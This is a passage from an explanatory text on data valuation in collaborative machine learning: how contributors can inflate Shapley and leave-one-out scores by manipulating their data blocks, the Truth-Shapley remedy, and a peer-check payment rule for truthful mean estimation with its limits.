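Zheng and colleagues tested the attack in three settings, each with three contributors and 11 or 12 blocks. The attacker sabotaged runs in all three settings. Only in the rent task did it also use all its data in runs where it should have used only some of its blocks.

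| Task | Rise in Shapley value | Rise in LOO value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting rents | 0.42 (139%) | 1.99 (53,265%) |
| Finding likely bank customers | 0.08 (106%) | 0.37 (5,539%) |
| Predicting diabetes | 0.16 (210%) | 0.70 (9,738%) |

They describe the largest LOO increase as four orders of magnitude, but an increase of 53,265% is a factor of about 534, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The percentage is so large mainly because the honest LOO value was only about 0.004, compared with about 0.30 for Shapley. In absolute terms, the LOO increases were between four and five times as large as the Shapley ones. LOO is more exposed because it puts all its negative weight on runs with just one block missing, and the attacker takes part in every such run used to value its own blocks. Shapley spreads the negative weight over many groups, including some without the attacker.

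Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, calculates a Shapley value for each contributor's whole dataset, then divides it among the blocks with a second Shapley calculation. A contributor's total therefore depends only on runs in which it supplies either everything or nothing. They prove that honest reporting then maximises a contributor's expected value, given its beliefs about what the others will report. LOO also meets this criterion if the analyst values each contributor as one unit.

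The guarantee assumes that each contributor believes its real data gives the best score in every group it joins. A contributor that knows its data is bad may not believe this. Hospital C lowers the score from 30 to 28 when it joins only A or only B. If C secretly withheld its records in those two runs, its Shapley value would rise from 2.33 to 3 points, even under Truth-Shapley. Truth-Shapley also does nothing about copying, because it still pays each account its ordinary Shapley value.

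### Checking contributors against one another

Truth-Shapley takes the final model as given, so it does not detect a contributor that invented its data from the start. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, address this for a simple task, estimating the mean of a normal distribution with known variance σ². The cheapest contributor collects all but one of the data points, and the second-cheapest collects one point as a check. The broker subtracts

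d × (difference between the two reported means)²

from a contributor's pay and adds a fixed amount that cancels the expected penalty for honest work.

If the other contributor is honest, the mean of a contributor's own real data is its best prediction of the other's mean, so inventing data only raises the expected penalty. The choice of d also discourages collecting too little data. A contributor that collects n points at a cost of c each can expect to lose cn + dσ²/n, plus a constant. With d = cN²/σ², this loss is smallest at n = N, the number of points that the broker asked for.

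Checking against a single point makes the payments very volatile. If the main contributor collects 100 points at $1 each, its pay has a standard deviation of about $14,000. Payments can also be negative. If two contributors had the same cost and collected 50 points each, the standard deviation would fall to about $141. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting the collection evenly like this when several contributors share the lowest cost.

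The method assumes that all contributors sample the same population. Two honest hospitals with different patients would report different means, and the method would penalise both. A similarity discount would instead penalise hospitals whose data were alike. The method also assumes that the broker knows the costs. More complex models would probably need more than one point as a check.

Honesty is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning it is a contributor's best choice if the others are honest. Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make collecting data the best choice whatever the others do. In the $100 example, the two contributors could collect nothing and agree to report the same invented mean. The main contributor would save its $100 and avoid the penalty, but still receive the $10,100 that the broker adds to offset the penalty an honest contributor would incur.
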